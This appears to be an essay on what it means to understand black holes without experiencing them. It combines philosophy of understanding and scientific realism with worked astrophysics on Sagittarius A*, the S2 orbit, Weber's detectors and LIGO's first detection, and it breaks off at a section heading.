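# Understanding what cannot be experienced: black holes, testimony and indirect evidence

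## What understanding is, and what a black hole is

A black hole is a region of space where gravity is so strong that nothing inside it, not even light, can get out. The nearest known black hole, Gaia BH1, is about 1,500 light-years away, according to NASA's *Black Hole Basics*. A spacecraft as fast as Voyager 1, which moves at about 17 kilometres a second, would take about 26 million years to get there, and a traveller who went in could never send back a report. No one has experienced a black hole, but astrophysicists say they understand black holes, at least in part. They can work out how wide one of a given mass must be, how gas behaves as it falls towards one and what happens when two collide. Whether that amounts to understanding depends on what understanding is, a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge.

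Understanding takes more than having the facts. The stock example, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, is a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but understands very little. Such a student might recite that Sagittarius A* (pronounced "A-star"), the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, has about four million times the mass of the Sun, and that the heaviest black hole on record has 66 billion times. But the same student might not be able to work out that if a black hole of the Sun's mass replaced the Sun, the Earth would stay in its orbit and get very cold. The student lacks a sense of how the facts fit together, and it is hard to see how a trip to a black hole would provide it.

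### Knowing that, understanding why, understanding a subject

Philosophers distinguish several states that people don't separate in everyday talk. A person can know that something is so, for instance that it is raining or that Sagittarius A* has the mass of four million Suns. Understanding-why means grasping why something is so, such as why a house burnt down or why no light comes out of a black hole. Someone who has it can explain the fact, apply the explanation to new cases and say what would change if the causes changed. Objectual understanding is understanding of a whole subject, such as politics, chemistry or black holes. The philosopher Stephen Grimm compares such a subject to a system whose parts depend on one another. For black holes, the parts would include mass, size, spin and the behaviour of nearby gas and stars.

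An item of knowledge can stand alone, while even a small piece of understanding links at least two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who knows that it is raining but knows next to nothing about why it rains or when it will stop. Someone who understands that the coffee spilled because a knee knocked the table has connected two events. Understanding also comes in degrees. A first-year student has some understanding of physics and the professor has more, so astrophysicists may well understand some parts of the subject of black holes better than others. NASA describes black holes as "much studied but not fully understood".

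Writers on the topic often say that a person who understands "grasps" or "sees" the connections, and these are metaphors. Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford who works mainly on ethics, replaces them with a list of abilities. Let p be the fact that needs explaining (the house burnt down) and q the reason for it (the wiring was faulty). Let p′ and q′ be a similar pair with the details changed, say a fire in a barn that began with an overloaded socket. On Hills's account a person who understands why p can:

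1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in their own words;
3. conclude from q that p, or that p is probable;
4. conclude from q′ that p′, or that p′ is probable;
5. give q as the explanation when told that p;
6. give q′ as the explanation when told that p′.

Hills treats all six abilities as necessary, though she allows that people have them to different degrees and may sometimes need others as well. Abilities 4 and 6, which involve a changed case, are the hardest to fake, because someone with a good memory could manage most of the others by rote.

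Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* discusses two examples that show what the list is meant to identify. In the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's example, a family comes home to find their house burnt down, and the young son asks the fire chief why. The chief says it was faulty wiring. The boy believes this reliable source, so he seems to know why the house burnt down. But he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and Pritchard thinks it wrong to say that he understands. In Hills's own example, a person accepts from a trusted authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, but has no answer when asked about fish or about animals kept in better conditions.

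Many philosophers think that understanding why something is so requires only knowledge. Aristotle held that it means knowing the cause. Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science, said that moving from knowing that something is so to understanding why takes "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Grimm counts Wesley Salmon, James Woodward, Michael Strevens and John Greco among the supporters of this view. Jonathan Kvanvig, Linda Zagzebski, Wayne Riggs and Pritchard deny that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Grimm takes a position in between. He agrees that understanding is knowledge of causes, but thinks it takes more than accepting a sentence of the form "p because of q". The person has to see how a change in one thing would lead, or fail to lead, to a change in the other, which the boy cannot do with the wiring and the fire.

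Another objection is that the abilities Hills describes are ordinary. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red takes an ability, because the person must be someone who would have noticed if it had been green. Christoph Kelp asks readers to imagine a being who knows everything but never uses that knowledge to draw an inference or make a prediction. If that being understands everything, then understanding cannot require actively using what one knows. Defenders of the ability view can reply that such a being would not understand, and the argument tends not to get past this disagreement.

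This quarrel matters less than it might seem for deciding who understands black holes. Both sides would say that a person who can only repeat the explanation has, at most, a very thin understanding. The abilities are also what an examiner can test, whether they constitute understanding or are only its usual signs. Whether one person can give another understanding by telling is a separate dispute. Sliwa (2017) raises a more serious worry in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objecting that Hills's list cannot account for the role of first-personal experience in moral understanding. A person could in principle have all six abilities without having undergone anything. Sliwa's point is about ethics, where having suffered plausibly teaches a person something about suffering. The same may not be true of physics, but the objection raises the possibility that experience is an ingredient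 of understanding that the list omits.

### Acquaintance and description

Russell (1912), in *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, made the classic attempt to say what experience adds to knowledge. He divided our knowledge of things into two kinds. A person has acquaintance with anything they are directly aware of, without inferring it or relying on any truths about it. Someone looking at a table is acquainted with a patch of brown, a shape and a feeling of hardness. Knowledge by description is knowledge that exactly one thing fits a phrase of the form "the so-and-so", such as "the man with the iron mask".

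According to Russell, a person at a table is acquainted with the colour and the hardness, but knows the table itself only by description, as the physical object that causes those sensations. He says the same of all physical objects and of other people's minds. Black holes are therefore not a special case because astronomers know them only by description, since by Russell's standard astronomers know their own desks in the same way.

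Russell does recognise degrees of distance. Bismarck's friends came as close to acquaintance with him as anyone can with another person. People who read about him in history books are further off, though they can still say who he was. Nobody knows who the man with the iron mask was, yet people know things about him that do not follow from his having worn a mask. Nobody knows anything about the longest-lived person who ever existed except what that phrase implies. Black holes fit on the same scale. "The most massive black hole in the universe" is like the longest-lived person, since nobody can say which one it is. Sagittarius A* is much closer to the Bismarck of the history books, because astronomers can point to it and know a good deal about it that no one could deduce from the words "the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way".

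Russell adds that a person can understand a statement only if it is made up entirely of things with which that person is acquainted. For a statement about Sagittarius A*, these would include a bright dot on a screen and general notions such as "heavier than" or "moves around". On this view, description is valuable because it lets people combine such things to "pass beyond the limits of our private experience".

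Philosophers still argue about whether the distinction can be applied consistently and whether acquaintance gives a person a better grasp of a thing, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*. The distinction is also about knowledge, and acquaintance alone does not bring understanding. Grimm describes a father who watches his son break out in hives and struggle for breath, and who knows that the boy has just eaten peanuts, but who fails to connect the two. The father sees the events himself but does not understand why they are happening. The harder question is whether understanding is possible without acquaintance, and black holes are a good case for asking it because their physics is so well worked out.

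### Escape speed and the event horizon

Throw a ball upwards and it falls back. Throw it fast enough and it never does. The speed at which it just gets away is the escape speed, and it depends on the mass of the body that the ball leaves and on how far from the centre the ball starts. A ball of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². To climb from a distance r to infinitely far away, against the gravity of a body of mass M, it must spend an energy of GMm/r, where G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity. The ball only just escapes when the two are equal. The mass of the ball cancels, which leaves

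v = √(2GM/r).

Squeezing the same mass into a smaller ball raises the escape speed at its surface. The speeds below, except the one in the last row, come from Astronomy Notes' *Black Holes*. White dwarfs and neutron stars are the dense remains of dead stars.

| Body | Radius | Escape speed |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 6,400 km | 11 km/s |
| Sun | 696,000 km | 620 km/s |
| White dwarf with the Sun's mass | 8,800 km | 5,500 km/s |
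| Neutron star with the Sun's mass | 17 km | 125,000 km/s |
| The Sun's mass at the limit | about 3 km | 300,000 km/s (speed of light) |

To find that limit, set v equal to the speed of light, c, and solve for the radius:

r = 2GM/c².

Physicists call this the Schwarzschild radius, after the German astronomer Karl Schwarzschild. For the mass of the Sun, it is 2.95 kilometres. The radius is proportional to the mass, so for Sagittarius A*, which has the mass of about 4.3 million Suns, it is 12.7 million kilometres, roughly eighteen times the radius of the Sun. The formula applies to black holes that do not spin. Real black holes spin, which reduces the radius by up to half.

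This derivation uses Newton's theory of gravity, which fails near a black hole, and a formula for kinetic energy that does not hold for light. The errors happen to cancel, and Einstein's theory, general relativity, gives the same radius. But in Newton's theory light could leave the surface, climb for a while and fall back, and a rocket that kept its engine running could escape as slowly as it liked. In Einstein's theory neither can happen, because every path open to a thing inside the radius leads further in. A student who has learnt only the escape-speed argument will get the radius right but wrongly think that the rocket could escape, which is the sort of mistake that Hills's changed cases reveal.

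Physicists once had similar trouble. Celotti, Miller and Sciama recount in *Astrophysical evidence for the existence of black holes* that Schwarzschild found his solution of Einstein's equations within two months of their publication in 1915. In the coordinates that everyone used, the solution breaks down at r = 2GM/c², and many physicists thought this reflected a real breakdown in nature. Georges Lemaître noted in 1933 that it was only an artefact of the mathematics. In 1939 Einstein published a paper arguing that no physical system could be that small. The same year, Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder showed that a ball of matter without pressure would collapse indefinitely, but a leading textbook published three years later left their result out. Better coordinates and a new generation of researchers cleared up the confusion from the 1950s. For some forty years, then, most of the field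 had the right equation but misread what it meant, which shows that people can have the facts and formulas well before they understand them.

Someone who can use the formula, rather than just recite it, can also work out that black holes are less dense on average the more massive they are. A person who has only learnt that "black holes are incredibly dense" would not expect this. NASA describes black holes as huge amounts of matter packed into very tiny spaces, and that is right for one with the Sun's mass, whose average density is about forty times that of an atomic nucleus. But the radius grows in proportion to the mass, and the volume grows as the cube of the radius, so the average density falls as the square of the mass. At a hundred million Suns, it is about the density of water, as Celotti and colleagues point out. For Sagittarius A*, it is about a thousand times the density of water.

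This report uses the definition that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), which says that a black hole is a region of spacetime from which nothing, not even light, can escape. Specialists have rival definitions for other purposes. A black hole divides space into an exterior, a boundary and an interior. The exterior is everything outside the Schwarzschild radius. Light from there can still reach a telescope, and far from the hole gravity is the same as it would be around any other body of equal mass. The boundary is the event horizon, which NASA's *The Anatomy of Black Holes* calls an "imaginary surface". It is not made of anything, so a person who fell through it would not hit anything there. Light and matter can enter the interior, but no signal from it ever reaches the outside.

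### Three senses of "unobservable"

People often call black holes unobservable, a word that can mean three things. Arguments about black holes go wrong when they switch between these meanings.

Some things are unobservable only in the sense that they are too faint or too far away for human senses. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is invisible to the naked eye but visible through a modest telescope, so few people would say that astronomers cannot observe it.

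A black hole neither emits nor reflects light, so even a bigger telescope pointed at a solitary one would show only darkness. Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974 that black holes give off a faint radiation, but it is far too weak for any present instrument to detect. Astronomers instead rely on indirect evidence, which comes from a thing's effects on something else. Hot gas around a black hole shines, stars orbit it, light from behind it bends, and two black holes that spiral together send out ripples in spacetime. The English clergyman John Michell recognized the principle in 1784, when he worked out that a star might be too massive and compact for its light to escape. He wrote that "we could have no information from sight" of such bodies, but that the motion of a shining body orbiting one might reveal it.

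The interior is unobservable in a much stronger sense, because the laws of physics prevent any signal from inside from reaching anyone outside. Michell's method doesn't help there, because although a black hole's mass affects the orbits around it, nothing that happens to matter after it crosses the horizon affects those orbits or anything else outside. The only way to observe the interior is to go in, and anyone who does cannot report back. The claim that no one can observe a black hole is therefore true of its interior, but the mass of Sagittarius A* can still be inferred from the orbits around it.

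### Four kinds of contact

A learner can be in contact with a subject in four different ways, and each can be present while others are missing.

One way to learn about a thing is through signals, which can be light, gravitational waves or anything else that it has given off or affected and that reaches the learner or their instruments. An astronomer who measures the orbit of a star near Sagittarius A* has such signals, while a student with a textbook has only a report of them.

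Another is the ability to derive claims about the thing and check them. This covers most of Hills's list and also lets a person discover their mistakes by calculation or measurement. Someone who can derive the density of a heavy black hole from r = 2GM/c² has some of this ability, even if they have never used a telescope.

Understanding also involves exchange with other people who know the subject. Hills's list already includes following another person's explanation and giving one's own. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, go further, favouring an account in which understanding is partly social. On that account, understanding a system means being able to pick out its features, convey them so that others can rebuild the picture in their own minds and, where this applies, control the system. Nobody can control a black hole, so only the first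 two abilities apply here.

The last is first-hand experience, which means perceiving or undergoing the thing itself. Russell's acquaintance is a strict version of it, and Sliwa's objection to Hills is a reason to take it seriously. No astrophysicist, student or language model has had first-hand experience of a black hole, although the people among them have at least felt weight and seen light. The lack of such experience therefore cannot explain any difference in how well they understand black holes.

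## The stars around Sagittarius A*: inferring a mass that cannot be seen

John Michell's suggestion that a shining body might reveal a dark one has had its best test at the centre of the Milky Way, about 27,000 light-years from Earth. Stars there circle a faint, flickering source, Sagittarius A*, and astronomers have followed some of them for more than thirty years. The orbits show how much mass is there, but they alone do not show whether it is a black hole.

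### Thirty years of tracking stars

Donald Lynden-Bell and Martin Rees speculated in 1971 that the Milky Way might have a giant black hole at its centre. Three years later Bruce Balick and Robert Brown found the compact radio source Sagittarius A*. *The Milky Way's Supermassive Black Hole* (Eckart, Hüttemann and colleagues, 2017) dates the first direct evidence to the 1990s, when two groups detected stars moving at high speed close to the source. Reinhard Genzel's group used the European Southern Observatory's telescopes in Chile, and Andrea Ghez's group used the Keck telescopes in Hawaii. Both observed in the infrared, because dust blocks visible light from the galactic centre.

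These early speeds left open the possibility that the mass was a cluster of faint stars, neutron stars or small black holes, as Genzel, Eisenhauer and Gillessen recall in *Experimental studies of black holes* (2024). Progress took a decade or two and required larger telescopes with adaptive optics, which use mirrors that change shape to cancel the blurring caused by the air. Astronomers were also lucky that some stars turned out to be much closer to Sagittarius A* than theorists had expected. In 2002 they saw one of these stars, S2, swing sharply around the source, and by 2010 both groups had worked out orbits for 10 to 20 stars. An instrument called GRAVITY now combines the light of four 8-metre telescopes in Chile and can fix a star's position to between 10 and 100 millionths of an arcsecond, or about 2 to 20 centimetres at the distance of the Moon.

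### Weighing the centre with one star

S2 takes 16.05 years to complete an orbit. The orbit is a long ellipse with a semi-major axis (half its length) of about 1,039 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

The calculation is easiest for a circle. Gravity pulls a star of mass m towards a central mass M with a force of GMm/r², and keeping the star on a circle at speed v takes a force of mv²/r. Set the two equal, and write the speed as the distance round the circle divided by the period, 2πr/P. The star's own mass cancels, which leaves

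M = 4π²r³/(GP²).

The same formula works for an ellipse if the semi-major axis, a, takes the place of r. Since the Earth goes round one Sun at 1 AU in one year, the constants come to 1 when distances are in AU, times in years and masses in Suns. Then

M = a³/P² = 1,039³/16.05² ≈ 4.35 million Suns.

Genzel and colleagues give 4.30 million solar masses, with an uncertainty of about half a per cent, from a fit to some 50 orbits. The gap is small, and it arises because the formula cubes the orbit's size, a, which magnifies the error in a rough value. Astronomers measure that size as an angle, 0.125 arcseconds, and need the distance to the galactic centre to convert it into a length. A 1 per cent error in that distance therefore becomes a 3 per cent error in the mass.

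Someone who understands why S2 takes 16 years to complete an orbit can also predict the period in other cases. If the central mass were twice as large, a star on the same ellipse would take only about 11 years. But if the same mass were packed into a smaller ball, S2's period would not change, which causes a problem later in the argument.

S2's orbit is an ellipse with an eccentricity of 0.884, so at its nearest the star is a(1 − e) = 1,039 × 0.116 ≈ 120 AU from the centre. That is about four times Neptune's distance from the Sun, or roughly 1,400 times the Schwarzschild radius of the central mass. S2 last passed this point in May 2018, at more than 2.5 per cent of the speed of light. Its speed and the strong gravity there allowed astronomers to look for two effects that Newton's theory leaves out.

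### Redshift and precession

Light loses energy as it moves away from a mass, which stretches its wavelength by a fraction GM/(rc²), or half the Schwarzschild radius divided by the light's starting distance from the mass. When S2 is closest to Sagittarius A*, this is about one part in 2,800, equivalent to an extra speed of about 100 kilometres a second away from the Earth. The star's motion adds about as much again, because moving clocks run slow. In 2018 the GRAVITY team detected the combined effect at about ten times the measurement uncertainty, and Ghez's group confirmed it the next year with different telescopes. On a scale where Newton's theory is 0 and Einstein's is 1, Genzel and colleagues put the result at 0.97 ± 0.05.

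The other effect is a slow turning of the whole ellipse, called precession. General relativity predicts that each orbit ends a little further round than the last, by an angle (in radians) of

3πR/[a(1 − e²)],

where R is the Schwarzschild radius. With R = 0.085 AU this gives 0.0035 radians, or 12.1 arcminutes, a fifth of a degree. At that rate the ellipse needs almost 29,000 years to turn once. The GRAVITY team reported the precession in 2020, at five times the uncertainty. Abd El Dayem, Abuter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving constraints on the extended mass distribution in the Galactic Center*, raised this to about ten times by adding data from three more stars. Their measured precession is 1.135 ± 0.110 times the predicted one.

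Matter spread along S2's path would turn the ellipse backwards, because the farther out the star travels, the more mass would pull it inward, making it turn back early. Abd El Dayem and colleagues see no sign of this and conclude that the orbit contains at most about 1,200 Suns' worth of stars, gas or dark matter, less than 0.03 per cent of the total mass.

### From a mass to a black hole

The orbits establish the mass without any assumption about what it consists of. They also show that it is compact, since nearly all of it must lie within 120 AU of the centre. Genzel and Ghez shared half of the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the citation credited them with discovering "a supermassive compact object", which is all that the orbits establish.

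Astronomers call the object a black hole by inference to the best explanation, which means concluding that a hypothesis is probably true because, if it were, it would explain the evidence better than any rival does. In *Astrophysical Black Holes in the Physical Universe*, Zhang (2010) accepts that a distant observer can never have direct evidence of an event horizon and proposes five tests for indirect evidence. Black holes should explain both what astronomers already knew and what they have found since, no observation should count against them, and the account of how they form and grow should make physical sense. The fifth test is that no other theory explains as much equally well. Everyone agrees that a black hole would account for S2's orbit, so the case for one at Sagittarius A* depends mostly on the fifth test.

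S2's orbit leaves room for alternatives to a black hole, because four million Suns spread evenly through a ball 120 AU in radius would be thousands of times thinner than air. A star cluster of that mass and size, however, would hold about 5 × 10¹⁵ Suns in each cubic parsec (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). Genzel and colleagues note that the central density in the galaxy NGC 4258 is more than a few billion Suns per cubic parsec, and that is already too high for a cluster of dead stars to last. S2's orbit requires a density about a million times higher, so the behaviour of ordinary stars under gravity is enough to rule out a cluster.

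A boson star is harder to exclude. This ball of hypothetical, weakly interacting particles would be only a few times wider than a black hole of the same mass. S2 never comes closer than 1,400 Schwarzschild radii, so it would move around a boson star just as it moves now. Genzel and colleagues object instead that nobody knows how a boson star would form, and that one that swallowed much ordinary matter would collapse into a black hole, which has probably happened at some time in most large galaxies. Simulated images of boson stars also seldom have a dark centre as large as radio astronomers see at Sagittarius A*. These are good reasons to consider a black hole more plausible, but a new idea about how boson stars form would weaken them.

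### A rival that still fits the orbits

The rival explanation that has attracted most attention lately is a core of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers use to explain why the outer stars of galaxies move so fast. Remo Ruffini, Carlos Argüelles and Jorge Rueda proposed the model in 2015. Their dark matter consists of fermions, particles that, like electrons, resist being packed together. This resistance could support a dense ball at the centre of the galaxy, while more of the same particles form a thin halo around it and keep the outer stars in orbit. "You don't need to put a black hole at the centre," Argüelles told BBC Sky at Night Magazine, in *Scientists thought they knew what's lurking at the centre of our Galaxy*.

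The heavier the particle, the smaller the ball. Physicists state the particle's mass in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and an electron has 511 keV. In *The dynamics of S-stars and G-sources orbiting a supermassive compact object*, Crespi, Argüelles and colleagues (2025) fitted S2's orbit with a black hole and with two versions of the core.

| Model | Precession per orbit | Dark matter between S2's nearest and farthest points |
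|---|---|---|
| Black hole | 12.035 arcminutes | none in the model |
| Core of 300 keV particles | 12.048 arcminutes | 0.0015 Suns |
| Core of 56 keV particles | −2.053 arcminutes | 19,500 Suns |

The evidence counts strongly against the lighter particle. It would turn the ellipse backwards, but the GRAVITY team sees it turn forwards. It would also put about sixteen times more matter inside the orbit than the limit set by Abd El Dayem and colleagues, although they derived that limit for somewhat different arrangements of matter. Crespi and colleagues found that their own, less precise data favoured the 56 keV core over the 300 keV one, but they warn against relying on this result and expect better measurements to reverse it.

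For the heavier, 300 keV particle, the predicted precession differs from the black hole's by 0.013 arcminutes per orbit, about a hundredth of the present uncertainty. A better measurement of S2 would not help much. Outside a round, non-spinning body, gravity depends only on the body's mass, and S2 always stays outside the 300 keV core, so it would follow the same path around a core or a black hole of the same mass. The tiny difference in the table comes mainly from the slightly different central masses in the two fits.

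This is a clear case of underdetermination, because the same orbit fits two theories that disagree about what is there. Eckart and colleagues had already suggested that black holes might be the prototype of underdetermination in astrophysics, and asked which observations could distinguish the competing theories. The problem extends beyond dark matter to different kinds of black hole. In *Testing the Spacetime Geometry of Sgr A\*, with the Relativistic Orbit*, Bambhaniya, Dalal and colleagues (2026) compared S2's path with those predicted for several kinds, and could not tell an ordinary black hole from an electrically charged one, or from one that has no singularity (a point of infinite density) at its centre.

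Critics have raised several objections to the dark-matter core. Bambhaniya and colleagues report one from Alexander Zakharov, who points out that stars inside a core of nearly constant density would all take about the same time to complete an orbit, whatever its size, and that real stars near the centre do not behave this way. But the objection applies only to stars that move inside the core, and S2 and its neighbours would all pass outside a core of 300 keV particles.

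Evidence from closer in is a bigger problem for the idea of a dark matter core. Bright spots of hot gas circle Sagittarius A* at four or five Schwarzschild radii. If they move on ordinary orbits, and if the dark centre of the radio image comes from the bending of light, Genzel and colleagues calculate that the dark matter particle would need a mass of about 500 keV. They think this is too heavy for the dark matter of the outer galaxy. Crespi and colleagues later put the likely range at about 200 to 378 keV and cite simulations in which a core of particles at the upper end of this range casts a shadow of nearly the observed size. The two groups disagree about whether a core can be compact enough. More detailed radio images, or a star that orbits well inside S2's path, could show who is right.

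Other galaxies also provide evidence against the core. A ball of fermions has a maximum mass, which is lower for heavier particles, and the largest known central objects have masses of more than ten billion Suns. A core could be that massive only if its particles were 13 keV or lighter, which is far too light to form the compact object in the Milky Way. Defenders of the model accept that a core above its maximum mass collapses into a black hole, so they still need giant black holes in other galaxies, which raises the question of why the Milky Way should be an exception. The cosmologist Harry Desmond calls the proposal "an interesting idea" in BBC Sky at Night Magazine, but adds that if other galaxies lacked black holes too, astronomers would have to find something else to regulate their gas and stop them forming stars.

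The black hole is still the better explanation, though mostly for reasons that have little to do with S2. Genzel and colleagues describe the evidence as impressive but "not (yet fully) conclusive". Despite this doubt, an astronomer can explain why S2's orbit takes 16 years and turns by 12 arcminutes, and say what would happen with a different mass, without knowing which of the two objects is there. Understanding black holes as a subject is more demanding, and for that purpose it matters a good deal whether this object is a black hole.

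### Accepting a theory without believing it

Some philosophers would conclude much less than Genzel does, and more data would not change their minds. Bas van Fraassen holds that science aims at theories that are right about everything people can observe. On his view, someone who accepts a theory believes it is right about observable things and works with it, but need not believe what it implies about unobservable things. An astronomer who agreed with him could use general relativity to predict S2's next close approach, in 2034, and plan observations of it while remaining undecided about whether there is a black hole.

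This case fits van Fraassen's view, since an astronomer who declines to choose between the black hole and the 300 keV core loses no prediction about S2. Scientific realists answer that a theory's success would be an odd coincidence if nothing like the things it describes existed. Einstein's equations gave the right redshift and precession for a mass millions of times the Sun's, decades before anyone could measure either. That is a strong argument for the compact mass and the gravity around it, but it doesn't favor the black hole over the core, because the core would produce the same redshift and precession.

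Realists also have to deal with Larry Laudan's 1981 point that many successful theories of the past turned out to be false. Some philosophers responded by retreating to entity realism, the view that we should believe in certain things, such as electrons, without believing the whole of any theory about them. Ian Hacking, for his version, argued that physicists have good reason to believe that electrons exist once they can spray them at a target to change something else.

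Because no one can manipulate black holes in experiments, Hacking concluded in 1989 that astrophysicists are stuck with van Fraassen's attitude, however much they know. He called a black hole as theoretical an entity as there could be and "in principle unobservable", though only its interior is unobservable in principle. He also doubted that anyone could confidently point to a place in the sky and say that there was a black hole there. He wrote this before anyone had tracked S2. Astronomers can now point to the place with great precision, but this doesn't rule out a dark-matter core, which would be in the same place.

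Hacking's test is also very strict. Nobody has ever manipulated S2, or any star except perhaps the Sun, and few people take this as a reason to doubt that stars exist. The obstacle is only distance, since spacecraft already use the gravity of planets to pick up speed and could use a black hole in the solar system the same way. Hacking could reply that he was talking about what people have reason to believe, which often depends on where they are. That is a fair reply, but it means his test measures how far away a thing is at least as much as how well astronomers know it.

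In 1993 Dudley Shapere made a more useful reply, pointing out that to "use" a thing can mean to manipulate it, as physicists do with electrons, or to employ it, as a sailor employs the stars to navigate. Astronomers use Sagittarius A* in the second sense. The GRAVITY team, for example, compared the redshifts of hydrogen and helium in S2's light to check that gravity affects both alike, and found that any difference was at most a few per cent. In 2018 other physicists used the light of quasars, very bright galactic centres almost certainly powered by black holes, to choose the settings in a test of quantum mechanics.

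Shapere's distinction defends much of astrophysics against Hacking, but not the belief in black holes. The redshift test would have worked just as well around a dark-matter core, and the quantum test needed only light that had been travelling for a very long time. Using something gives us reason to believe in whatever makes it useful, which in these examples is a strong source of gravity or an old source of light.

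In *Extragalactic Reality Revisited*, Allzén (2023) concludes that other entity realists can't do better. Nancy Cartwright lets people infer the most likely cause of what they see, but wants direct experimental tests, which nobody can perform on a black hole. Anjan Chakravartty reserves belief for properties that are causally connected to our instruments. Allzén argues that even a black hole's mass fails this condition, because astronomers need a theory of motion under gravity to calculate the mass from the orbits around the black hole. He suggests that realists who believe in black holes may need criteria that start from how scientists now reason.

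This objection seems too severe when applied to mass. If relying on a law of gravity disqualifies the mass of Sagittarius A*, it also disqualifies the mass of the Sun, which astronomers calculate with the same formula, using the Earth's orbit instead of S2's. The objection is stronger against the claim that the object is a black hole. That claim depends on ruling out alternatives, often with the help of general relativity itself, and at least one alternative still fits the orbits.

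## The first gravitational-wave detection: accepting a result no one can check alone

Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime that slightly stretch and squeeze distances as they pass. Einstein predicted them in 1916, and in September 2015 two instruments in the United States made the first detection, of waves from a pair of merging black holes. The paper that announced it had more than a thousand authors. Anyone with a calculator can get the mass of Sagittarius A* from the size and period of one star's orbit, but none of those authors could have checked everything in the paper. Physicists accepted the result anyway, although they had rejected an earlier claim to have detected the waves.

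### Weber's bars

Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, began building detectors around 1960. Each was an aluminium cylinder weighing more than a tonne, which a passing wave should set ringing at about 1,660 vibrations a second. Crystals around the cylinder turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. Many other things make a cylinder ring, including the heat in the metal, so Weber ran detectors about 1,000 kilometres apart, in Maryland and at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and looked for pulses that appeared in both at once. According to *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016), he listed 17 of them in 1969 and said the probability that they were all accidental was incredibly small.

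Other physicists took Weber's evidence seriously. *"Sufficiently Advanced Technology" for Gravitational Wave Detection* (2019) quotes a 1972 review in which William Press and Kip Thorne called it "fairly convincing". About ten groups tried to repeat his results and none could, according to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010). Richard Garwin of IBM built a detector much like Weber's, and in six months it picked up a single pulse, which *Gravitation radiation observations* (2017) attributes to noise.

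Weber's claims had other problems. Waves as strong and frequent as he reported seemed to mean that the Milky Way was losing mass faster than the motions of its stars allow. He also reported pulses that coincided with those of a detector in Rochester, New York, but the two groups had recorded their times in different time zones, so the pulses were really four hours apart. This suggested that his method could find coincidences in noise. Weber never accepted that he had been wrong, although by the mid-1970s other groups had much more sensitive detectors and still saw nothing. *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) adds that the far more sensitive laser instruments of later decades never found events of that size either.

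The failed replications were not decisive by themselves, because a detector that records nothing may be a bad detector. Physicists could not settle this by checking whether it picked up gravitational waves, because they disagreed about whether there were any to pick up. The sociologist Harry Collins, who began interviewing the physicists in 1972, called this circular problem the experimenter's regress and argued that data alone cannot resolve it. Physicists partly addressed it by giving a bar a small push of known strength and checking whether the push registered. A real wave might differ from the test push, so this was not conclusive, but together with the time-zone mistake and the missing mass it left little reason to believe Weber.

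### A change of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) made the first detection with two instruments, one at Hanford in Washington State and the other about 3,000 kilometres away at Livingston, Louisiana. Each has two 4-kilometre arms that form an L. A laser beam splits in two, and each half travels along one arm, bounces off a mirror and returns to meet the other. If a gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, the halves fall out of step and the brightness of the combined light changes.

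Physicists describe the strength of the wave by its strain, h, which is the difference in arm length divided by the length of an arm. Abbott (2016), in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, gives a peak strain of 1.0 × 10⁻²¹. (Abbott is the first name in the alphabetical list of authors.) The change in length is therefore

ΔL = hL = 10⁻²¹ × 4,000 m = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m,

or about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Weber's type of bar could manage a strain of about 10⁻¹⁶ for short pulses, according to *The Search for Gravitational Waves*, which is 100,000 times larger. LIGO can measure a distance smaller than an atom because the laser beam covers a huge number of atoms on each mirror and averages over them. The mirrors hang from four-stage pendulums on platforms that counteract the shaking of the ground, and together these reduce it more than ten billion times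 at frequencies above 10 hertz (cycles per second).

On 14 September 2015, at 09:50:45 Universal Time, a signal reached Livingston and, 6.9 milliseconds later, Hanford. A wave moving at the speed of light takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between them. Over a fifth of a second, the signal went through about eight cycles as its frequency rose from 35 to 150 hertz, where it was strongest, and then it died away. Physicists named it GW150914, after the date.

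The rise in frequency is what two orbiting bodies should produce. They lose energy to gravitational waves, so they move closer together and circle faster. How quickly the frequency f climbs depends on a combination of the two masses that physicists call the chirp mass:

(m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5) = (c³/G) × [(5/96) π^(−8/3) f^(−11/3) ḟ]^(3/5),

where ḟ is the rate at which f increases. Everything on the right-hand side is either a constant or something that can be read off the signal, and the result is about 30 Suns. If the two bodies have equal masses, each must be about 35 Suns, for a total of 70. With unequal masses the total would be higher.

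The wave has two crests for every orbit, so at 150 hertz the bodies were orbiting each other 75 times a second. The formula that gives the mass of Sagittarius A* from the orbit of S2 also gives the distance between these bodies, which is about 350 kilometres for a total mass of 70 Suns and a period of 1/75 of a second. The Schwarzschild radii of two black holes with that total mass add up to about 210 kilometres, so they would just fit. Two neutron stars would be small enough but far too light. A neutron star and a black hole could have the right chirp mass only if the black hole were so heavy that the pair merged at a much lower frequency. That leaves two black holes as the only known pair that matches the signal. As with Sagittarius A*, this is an inference to the best explanation that relies on general relativity.

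### Matching the data against calculated waves

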